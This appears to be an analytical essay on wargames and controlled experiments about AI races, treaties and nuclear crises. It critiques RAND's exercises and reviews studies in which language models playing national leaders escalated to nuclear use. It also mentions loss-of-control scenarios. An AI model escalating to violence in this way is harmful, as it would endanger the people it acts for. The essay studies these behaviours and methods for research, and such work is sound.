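| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | By October 2025 |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | By April 2026 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Loss of control, five scenarios | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Economic effects, two scenarios | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
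| European cyber misuse | 3 | By July 2026 |

Both syntheses may include a Business and Civil Society game played in autumn 2025, and the six Cyber Surprise sessions may well be among the 26 games on loss of control. Even the table's inflated total of 88 is far below the "hundreds" of simulations that RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page mentions. Many of the others may have been training sessions or too recent to write up, but readers cannot tell whether they had similar outcomes.

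Even if an idea came up "in all exercises", most players may never have thought of it, or may have disagreed with it. Suppose each player independently has a one-in-five chance of raising an idea. In a group of 12, the chance that at least one person raises it is 93 per cent, and the chance that it comes up in all four runs is about 75 per cent. Smith and colleagues are careful about this in places, as when they write that "at least some" players in every run wanted plans to continue developing AI for cyberdefence.

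The notetakers also affect the results. They record capabilities that players ask for and ones that the discussion seems to imply. Because they look for issues, capabilities and playbooks, the reports are full of all three. If a group thought the government should stop a dangerous project and needed no new capability to do it, that view would fit these categories poorly.

For the economic report, RAND staff used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. Reviewers can check a doubtful sentence against the notes fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to notice that a summary of 26 games had left out a minority's objection. RAND could reassure readers by publishing how many players in each session supported and opposed each proposal.

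Agreement between groups playing different scenarios is more informative than agreement between groups playing the same one. If four groups with the same script ask for faster attribution, the script may be the reason. If players also ask for it after a biological accident or a disinformation campaign, that explanation is weaker, though all the scenarios come from the same institute, follow the same template and involve many of the same kinds of player. The need to judge AI systems without relying on their developers holds up quite well by this test, because it came up in Two Moonshots, the European exercises and the economic games, which had different crises and players from different countries.

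### A rival whose moves are already written

The main strength of the Day After design is that every group faces the same events. If one group wants to strike China and another wants to call Beijing, the difference must come from the players, the facilitator or chance, because China behaved the same way in both games. In a free-form game, the team playing China might have been friendlier to the second group.

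This design prevents the exercises from showing how two sides affect each other. Players in Two Moonshots can recommend an entente, but no Chinese player can accept it, reject it, or sign and then cheat. A group that chooses to race will not provoke its rival into racing harder. The method therefore covers only how one side comes to prefer restraint or attack. The exercises either script the other parts of a coordination failure or leave them out.

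RAND has also built *Tsunami*, a game about national leaders who are introducing AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural pressures. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons about how nations may behave as AGI develops and spreads, and about how to design games on the subject. Players act as competing nations and have to react to each other's moves, so one may see a threat in a gesture that another meant as reassurance. This interaction also makes runs of the game hard to compare, since one bold early move can make two runs very different.

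The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has combined human players with an AI opponent. In its *Red Kraken* exercise, members of two US House committees played the US government, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent can respond to the players and be reused with many groups. But an agent trained on past attacks may be more likely to attack than to negotiate, so it seems poorly suited to testing whether an offer of cooperation would succeed.

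RAND could add a human rival with little extra effort by using two rooms. One group would play the American committee and another its Chinese counterpart, each with its own briefing on the same cyberattack. Between turns, each group would send one message and one action to the other. The Berlin game of 1961 worked similarly. RAND could still keep the opening fixed and compare the first turns across many pairs of groups. In the second turn, it would learn whether the "no-regret" measures alarm the other side and whether anyone answers the back channel.

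Two rooms would also help with the reports' biggest weakness, which is that listing what players wanted does not show that any of it would work. Players under pressure will ask for almost anything that sounds useful, and nobody in a two-hour meeting has to say what it would cost. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with a new capability for the players, such as rapid attribution, or with better-protected infrastructure. They also want players to criticise finished playbooks instead of just asking for them.

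This would turn the exercise into what Bartels calls a game of alternative conditions. RAND should assign similar groups to each version at random and record the players' choices before discussion begins, because a senior official who speaks first can sway the whole group. If players who can identify the attacker still prepare to fight China, attribution is less valuable than the earlier groups supposed. If they change course, it is at least worth asking engineers whether they could build such a capability, which the script assumes.

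## Controlled experiments with human players

Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of a rule from the effect of who is playing. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each group plays with or without treaty inspectors. Luck then determines which version gets the cautious players and lenient facilitators, and researchers can calculate how large a difference in results luck is likely to produce. If ten groups play each version and every group has an even chance of keeping its treaty, the number of treaties kept will differ between the versions by four or more about one time in nine, but by six or more only about once in 85. A difference of six is therefore good evidence that the inspectors had an effect. The number of groups matters more than the number of players, because players in the same group influence each other's decisions.

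Economists have run controlled experiments with human players on shared dangers, mostly with climate change in mind, and political scientists have run them on nuclear crises. Experiments on AI races are newer and rarer.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied whether people would pay to avert a shared loss. Six players each started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had not paid in, and the fund bought a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

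Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90 per cent, only about half reached it.

A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk of loss is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Missing the target is therefore a coordination failure only in the 90 per cent version, which resembles a stag hunt because paying makes sense only if a player expects the others to pay too.

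*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version as a baseline and compared it with groups whose members started with unequal amounts, between €20 and €60. The inequality led to an unfair division of the effort. Teams in AI games usually start with unequal resources too.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied what players knew about the danger they faced. They randomly assigned 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to four versions of a game, with ten groups of ten in each version. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions,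 but neither was binding.

In the second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was fixed at €15, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after the players had paid. The fourth version combined both kinds of uncertainty.

| What players didn't know | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Players who kept their pledge | Groups that avoided the loss |
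|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 25% | 0 of 10 |

The numbers of chips are averages per group. When players didn't know the threshold, they promised more and paid about half as much.

The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth saves €6 by buying none but loses €15 along with everyone else. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player on top of the usual 5 cents. An expensive chip then costs its buyer €1 and is worth only 20 cents to them but €2 to the group, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

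In most formal models of an AI race, restraint becomes stable once the shared danger is large enough. In this experiment, players also needed to know what would trigger the danger, while uncertainty about how bad it would be hardly mattered. AI developers are in a harder position because nobody can say at what level of capability a system would escape control.

Better science might help, but it would have to be very precise. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty about the threshold and fail above it, and their laboratory results strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, players have a reason to buy the last chips only if they can place the threshold within a range of about 16 chips, but the range in that experiment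 was 100 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend using treaties to change the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so each country wanted to join if it expected the others to. An AI treaty could similarly deny advanced chips to countries that refuse inspection.

In both failures in the version without uncertainty, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. If 2 per cent of players do this, about 18 per cent of ten-person groups will contain at least one such player. More talk might not have helped. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which communication improved results, even in culturally mixed groups, but did not sway genuine free riders.

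These games leave out an important feature of an AI race, the prize for being first. A player who holds back money gains only the money they save. If companies knew exactly where the danger began, they might well race up to that point, so the good results with a known threshold may not carry over to AI.

### Two companies in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) included a prize. They recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Unsafe development moved a company 1.5 steps forward instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds.

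The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and companies that tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

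The payoffs may explain the first result. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize, and its risk of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum. It can expect about 103 units when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90 per cent, so the temptation to cheat once is nearly the same. Yet if both companies always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 27 units at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. In a version that the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, each can expect 61 units. That is slightly more than they would earn by always choosing Safe, so a race in that version isn't a coordination failure.

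The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a participant who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 65 per cent.

Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. The paper attributes this to fear of falling behind, but a simpler possible explanation is that a company that loses the race in the game never suffers a setback, so Unsafe choices carry no risk for it unless it catches up. In the real world, a laggard's unsafe system could harm everyone, including the laggard.

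These patterns are also only associations and may not be causal, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. The researchers controlled the maximum risk, but the participants' own earlier choices determined who was behind and what each opponent did, so neither was randomly assigned. The researchers could test whether the strongest association is causal by pairing participants with a computer opponent that chooses Unsafe in randomly selected rounds.

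Because the experiment had no treaty and participants could always see their opponent's last choice, accumulated risk and progress, it can't show what inspection adds. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, commitment, transparency and coordinated slowdowns among the things to test next.

### Wargames with a control group

Experimental wargames use richer situations. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) studied whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. In their online game, SIGNAL, three players compete for territory, resources and infrastructure on an invented map over five rounds, and two of them have nuclear weapons. These two had only high-yield weapons in 209 games, and in another 216 they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable electronics. The 1,275 players came from a Berkeley laboratory, the crowd-work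 site Amazon Mechanical Turk and a convenience sample.

Reddie and Goldblum's estimates imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games both with and without the extra weapons. The extra weapons may still have had an effect, because the margin of error is wide. Given a rate of 73 per cent without them, the data are compatible with a rate of about 64 to 81 per cent with them.

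Since players knew the fifth round was the last, Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without it. The implied rates of nuclear use fell to about 61 per cent without the extra weapons and 66 per cent with them, a difference that could still be due to chance. This implies that in roughly one control game in eight, nuclear use began only in the last round. Some games would see first use in any given round, so this is at most weak evidence of a last-turn effect.

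Reddie and Goldblum also put similar situations to 208 people in a survey, and here the extra weapons had a large effect. About a third of respondents who had only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use, compared with over 60 per cent of those who had the full range. However, respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked. The effect was smaller when only the actions they ranked in their top five or top three were counted, and it was no longer statistically significant for the top choice alone. RAND's Day After exercises may have the same problem, because players can also recommend many measures without giving anything up. Asking players to rank their recommendations would be an easy improvement.

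In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied teams instead of individuals. Their 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour seizes a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invades and considers a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly assigned whether each team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether the enemy had one that could disable the team's.

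| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Has the cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Has the cyber weapon, vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| No cyber weapon, vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| No cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. If the four conditions had roughly equal numbers of teams, about nine teams used them in the second, all of which had the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon had no effect, there would be less than a 1 in 500 chance that all nine would be in the half of teams that had it. The differences in nuclear alert, and the difference between 21 and 11 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

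Many teams with the vulnerability said it made them more cautious, whereas many scholars had expected a state to strike early because it feared losing control of its weapons. Some vulnerable teams, however, planned to automate the launch of their weapons or delegate it to lower-level commanders, which raises the risk of an accident. Teams with the cyber weapon seemed overconfident in it, even though the cards describing the weapon and the vulnerability used almost equally uncertain wording. In the second scenario, about 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans.

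The experiment helps to interpret RAND's Cyber Surprise, in which many players wanted to use their access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Those players had both a fear and an opportunity, and RAND's script couldn't separate the effects of the two. The experiment suggests that the opportunity is more dangerous. However, the experiment's cyber weapon was unrealistically powerful. Schneider and colleagues chose it as a worst case and say that such a weapon would be unlikely to exist unless a state had built a highly centralised command system with few backups. *Cyber operations and nuclear stability* argues that centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

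In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial to test how a rival's use of AI affects strategy. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and CSIS varied what they knew about how far a rival power had built AI into its security institutions. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. The games involved AI that a rival already uses in a crisis, so they didn't test how officials would react to a rival about to build something far more powerful.

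### Small stakes, students and officials

One objection to these experiments is that losing €15 is very different from losing a war. Small stakes could make players too reckless, because no real disaster follows, or too cooperative, because the prize is too small to tempt them. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie defends games on the grounds that survey respondents have "no skin in the game", while players with something to win are arguably more likely to show how they would respond. This is a fair argument for using games over surveys, but players still have far less at stake than leaders who could lose a career or a city.

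Random assignment makes the comparison between two versions of a game much more reliable than the overall rate of any behaviour. SIGNAL's implied rate of nuclear use is about 73 per cent, while in the game run by Schneider and colleagues only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons even in the second scenario. SIGNAL's players were anonymous individuals competing for a high score with coloured territories, whereas the teams debated for hours as a cabinet. Neither figure is an estimate of how often governments would use nuclear weapons. If inspectors halved cheating in a laboratory game, that would be some reason to expect them to reduce it elsewhere, though the amount of cheating would surely differ.

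Most laboratory evidence on shared danger comes from students, who took part in all but one of the 20 related studies that Barrett and Dannenberg list. The wargames had more experienced players. In the cyber experiment, 56 per cent of players were senior professionals with at least 15 years of experience, and only 18 per cent were students or in entry-level jobs. But Schneider and colleagues leave a detailed comparison by expertise to future research.

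SIGNAL allows a partial comparison. Work experience in national security made no clear difference to whether players used nuclear weapons at all, but games with more such players saw more use of high-yield weapons. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first, though this result was only marginally significant. Reddie and Goldblum tested many traits, so one or two would probably appear to matter by chance. Their results are no reason to dismiss student players, but very few of their players can have been presidential advisers.

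A better test would have groups of officials and groups of students play the same AI game, with inspectors randomly assigned to half the groups of each kind. If inspectors helped both kinds about equally, researchers could do most of their work with students and bring in officials only to check the main results.

Experimental control makes games less realistic. To keep teams comparable, Schneider and colleagues gave them no live opponent and nobody to decide the results of their actions, so a team never learned whether its threat had worked. SIGNAL has live opponents, and its players made and broke alliances and asked one another for promises not to use nuclear weapons first. But they could carry out only the moves its fixed rules allow, so they could not have set up a joint laboratory, for example. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* compares good experimental games to chess,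 which allows great creativity within strict rules. Unlike chess players, however, diplomats can sometimes renegotiate what counts as winning.

### Claims from AI games that experiments could test

Several claims from the free-form AI games need only one change to the rules to become testable.

| Claim | Difference between the two versions | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Verification protects treaties | Working inspections from the start, or none | Treaties still intact at the end |
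| A known last turn causes betrayal | Fixed number of turns, or a chance of ending after each | Breaches in each turn |
| Early trust leads to good endings | Several turns of small joint projects before the race, or none | Treaties signed and kept |
| China is the more responsible power | The names of China and the United States swapped, with all else the same | Breaches by each country |
| A clear danger line helps cooperation | Players know which capability is unsafe, or only a range | Teams that stop in time |

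Existing experiments don't show whether knowing which turn is last changes how people play, because SIGNAL always announced the number of rounds and the AI race experiment always left it to chance. Researchers could test this by adding a second version of either experiment, with the other kind of ending and the same average number of rounds.

The main obstacle is the number of games needed. If teams broke 80 per cent of treaties without inspectors and 50 per cent with them, researchers would need nearly 40 groups in each version of the game to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If inspectors reduced breaches only to 70 per cent, researchers would need almost 300 groups in each. By comparison, few of the 43 recorded runs of *Intelligence Rising* produced a treaty.

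An experiment would therefore have to be much shorter than a free-form game. It could begin with a treaty already in force, last four quick turns and give each team a few fixed actions, such as complying, cheating in secret or paying for an inspection. Players could not invent a better treaty, so free-form games would still be useful for finding ideas to test.

Organisers of longer games could still assign facilitators to groups at random with almost no extra effort. If they also published how each game ended, readers could see how much the results depend on who makes the rulings.

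## Language models as players and referees

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could play the many runs that such experiments need. Few organisers could recruit almost 300 human groups for each version of a game, but models can play hundreds of runs in hours, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), competitors wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Designers can also change one rule and rerun the game with identical players, which is impossible with people because they remember the last run.

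Running a simulation more times reduces random error but can't reveal a model's bias, because every copy of the model shares it. Suppose a model breaks treaties 30 percentage points more often than officials would. A thousand runs would measure the model's rate to within about 3 points, but the result would still be about 30 points higher than the officials' rate.

### Early escalation and a comparison with experts

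In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated 14 days of interaction between eight invented countries, all run by copies of the same model. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one starting after an invasion and one starting after a cyberattack.

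All five models escalated early, and none later de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. Countries built up their armed forces in every scenario, although disarmament was available and would have improved their political stability. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7 per cent.

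Counts of violent acts are a better guide to how dangerous each model was than the researchers' escalation score. The score subtracts 2 points for a peaceful action and adds 4 for posturing and 60 for a nuclear strike. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 with no violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 despite some nuclear strikes. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions, so its posturing added up.

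*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Unlike the study by Rivera and colleagues, it had humans and models play the same game. The players advised the US president during a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. By the second of two moves, an American AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. For each set-up, one model simulated 80 games, writing the whole team's discussion each time.

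GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. A match means that the difference in how often they chose the action wasn't statistically significant, which is a weak form of agreement. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could count as a match if half of the teams choose an action.

An experimenter cares more about whether models respond to a change in the game as people do. The experts' choices depended on whether China wanted to escalate, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no clear effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. The match for the two newer models is encouraging, but it covers only three changes, two of which had no detectable effect on the experts.

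Unlike the experts, members of the simulated teams rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon for targeting more than the experts did. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices. Such models would be poorly suited to studying how a cautious president and a reckless one might handle the same AI treaty.

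### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, declared an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the declaration. Of the 30 available actions, eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and the other ten were nuclear, from a vague warning to an attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them. Both sides'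 moves took effect simultaneously, and a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one.

The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for military targets, in 95 per cent of games. The headline of *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same percentage for threats, but the paper reports it for use as well. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. No model chose a concession in any game. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme nuclear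 action.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Made strategic nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline and the scenarios could both have contributed. Two games ended with nuclear strikes exactly at the deadline, which suggests a last-turn effect, but the games with deadlines also used different, often more frightening scenarios. In one, each side was told that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline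 from that of the rest of the scenario. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate them.

The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' ranks. Against a major conventional attack (ranked 80), a tactical nuclear strike (450) opened a gap of 370, while moving nuclear weapons forward (175) opened a gap of only 95. A threat to destroy cities (850) counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models couldn't see these numbers, but they could see how much territory they had gained or lost each turn.

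In Payne's games, one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and the scoring gave no reward for ending a crisis peacefully. By that scoring, mutual escalation wasn't a coordination failure, because no outcome was better for both sides. Each side also learned of the other's declared intention only after both had moved, so a promise of restraint came too late to reassure the other side that turn. The games are good evidence of how these models fight over territory under pressure, but they provide little evidence about whether the same models would keep a treaty that benefited them both.

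### Training text or the aim of the game

The War on the Rocks article describes a game whose designers expected similar escalation but at first didn't find it. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the models set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

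The article suggests that the aims of a game, rather than the models' dispositions, may cause escalation. It responds to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which attributes escalation to the text that models train on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, but voice their doubts in private meetings that don't appear in the training data. Rivera and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, also suspects the training data, but The Decoder quotes her as saying that "we don't really know why" models escalate.

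The article reports only a few runs of each version and says that these can't settle the matter. Suppose there were three, all peaceful. If the true rate of nuclear use were 95 per cent, as in Payne's games, that result would occur about once in 8,000 attempts, so something about the set-up almost certainly matters. But three peaceful runs are compatible with any rate up to about 63 per cent, so they can't show that the models were reliably peaceful.

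They also cannot show which part of the set-up matters. Red's new aim is the obvious reason for the change in the third version. But the peaceful versions differed from Payne's games in at least two ways, because the models had no assigned aims and no menu. Payne's menu has ten nuclear options, which may suggest that nuclear weapons are a normal choice, but it also has eight concessions, and the models chose none of them.

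The two explanations are compatible, because training text could determine what a model does once someone tells it to win. Payne's results suggest that both matter, since GPT-5.2 behaved very differently across scenarios and the models also differed from each other within the same scenario. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 playing itself stopped at signalling, whereas Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. Payne suspects that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that a deadline could overcome, but he can't check this without access to OpenAI's training details.

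Researchers could separate the effects of aims and menus by running four versions of one crisis, with or without an assigned aim, and with either a menu of moves or free choice. A hundred runs of each version, with several models, would be feasible. To test the training explanation, they could keep the game the same and further train two copies of one model, one on accounts of crises that ended in compromise and the other on classic deterrence theory. If the first copy escalated less, the training text would be at least part of the cause.

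### Models in an AI race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play a game about a race between AI companies, which Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people. They added races with three to five companies. Before interpreting the models' choices, they tested whether each model understood the game by asking 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs.

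Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated what they could expect to earn. Supplying the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels of the two choices, could alter a model's later decisions even though the game stayed the same. An arithmetic mistake may therefore explain why a model races recklessly.

In the nine-round race between two companies, choosing Unsafe once against a rival that always chooses Safe gains about 40 units, even if the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent. With five companies, the prize is split more ways, so each earns only about 18 units by staying safe, while a company that chooses Unsafe once can expect about 90. The gain rises to more than 70 units, yet the models' Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of companies. Pham and colleagues treat their results as exploratory and limited to the models and instructions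 they tested.

Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could also respond quite differently to their rivals and to being behind, and the human players varied more than the models did. This variation matters for treaties because the average rate of Unsafe choices doesn't determine how often an agreement holds. Suppose half of all people always hold back and half always choose Unsafe. Half of them would then keep an agreement to hold back for all nine rounds of a race. A model that chooses at random each round has the same average rate, but would keep the agreement in only one race in 512.

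Other research on negotiation between models has mostly dealt with commerce. *Advancing AI Negotiations* found that warmth, dominance and planning affected how well the agents did, much as established theory predicts for people. *TradeWar* (2026) presents a simplified trade negotiation in which models adapt to each other, and describes it as a testbed not meant for prediction or policy advice. Neither study involves an arms treaty in which one side can cheat in secret and cause a disaster for both. The AI race game has no treaty either, so adding one with optional inspections would be a useful next step.

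### Consistent rulings and accurate ones

Models can also referee games for human players. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* gives one player's moves and the headlines that followed in an AI-adjudicated zombie-outbreak game on Providence, an online wargaming platform. The player had already played an earlier version with a human referee. Each turn, players wrote a paragraph about each action and its purpose, then received a private briefing and a set of news stories. There were seven stories in the first turn and 14 in the second, far more than a hurried game master could write between rounds of an AI Futures exercise.

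A referee that produces many rulings can still get them wrong. The player, representing the United States, asked the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to form a joint task force, partly to gain influence in China's neighbourhood. A week later in the story, headlines reported the partnership. The player then made nearly the same request to the African Union, also encouraging it to denounce Russia and China, and again got a task force. The two rulings are consistent, but ASEAN probably wouldn't agree so quickly, because its members normally decide by consensus and include close partners of China. A realistic-looking news story may also discourage players from questioning a ruling.

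Even the consistency of a model's rulings needs testing, because relabelling the choices affected models so much in the AI race. Organisers could submit the same action in several wordings, swapping the countries' names in some of them, and check whether the ruling changes. To test accuracy, they could mix the model's rulings with those of human experts and have other experts judge them without knowing who made which. Past crises are a poor test because the model's training data may include how they ended.

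A consistent error would do little harm if it affected both versions of an experiment equally. If a model referee lets cyberattacks succeed too often both with and without inspectors, the comparison between the two versions might still be roughly right. But if the referee overestimates how often inspectors catch cheats, every extra run will add false support for inspections. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each day's actions to the players, while fixed numbers set the effects on armies and economies. A narrator and players trained on similar texts may both treat a routine military exercise as a threat.

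US military colleges are also experimenting with AI. War Room (2026) reports that some Army War College seminars used language models to speed up rulings in the 2026 academic year, after games with strict rules and slow adjudication had produced mixed results. The Naval War College was more cautious in Global 21, a wargame with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Simulation software helped determine which ships each side could find and track, but human adjudicators handled the tactical decisions, and language models helped only with analysis.

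Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, who describe the game, warn that designers can end up shaping a game around its software. If a simulation takes an hour to run, for example, they may fit the turns around it. The game was about senior commanders' decisions, but the simulations also needed exact courses, speeds and numbers of missiles, so the college assigned extra people to supply them. A game about AI treaties could have the same problem if its referee needed exact quantities of chips and players spent their time on those instead of on the treaty's terms.

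For the analysis, staff gave game data to an AI system and kept its findings separate from the human analysts' until they compared the two. This makes the AI's omissions easier to spot than in RAND's reviews of finished summaries. Compton and colleagues concluded that the AI tools were improving but couldn't yet handle the complexity of wargame data. Panda and Reddie also recommend using models for supporting work, such as writing scenarios, preparing answers to players' questions and searching debriefs for cases where players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions.

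### Using models before and alongside people

Model players are already useful for testing a game's rules. Before inviting officials to a treaty game, a designer could have several models play it a few hundred times. If the same move wins every time, or no one pays for an inspection, the payoffs probably need adjusting. Models could also search a draft treaty for loopholes.

Models' behaviour matters in its own right if governments consult them in a crisis. The War on the Rocks article argues that wargames should study AI players too, because mixed teams of humans and AI may make future strategic decisions. But games between models alone wouldn't show whether officials take a model's advice. To test this, researchers could randomly assign human teams a cautious or an aggressive model adviser and compare what the teams do.

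Using models in place of officials is much harder. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract nuclear games between models offer limited insight into real escalation. It instead explores more concrete scenarios using a model supplied with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises. Better source material may make the play more plausible, but only a comparison with people can show whether it resembles what officials would do.

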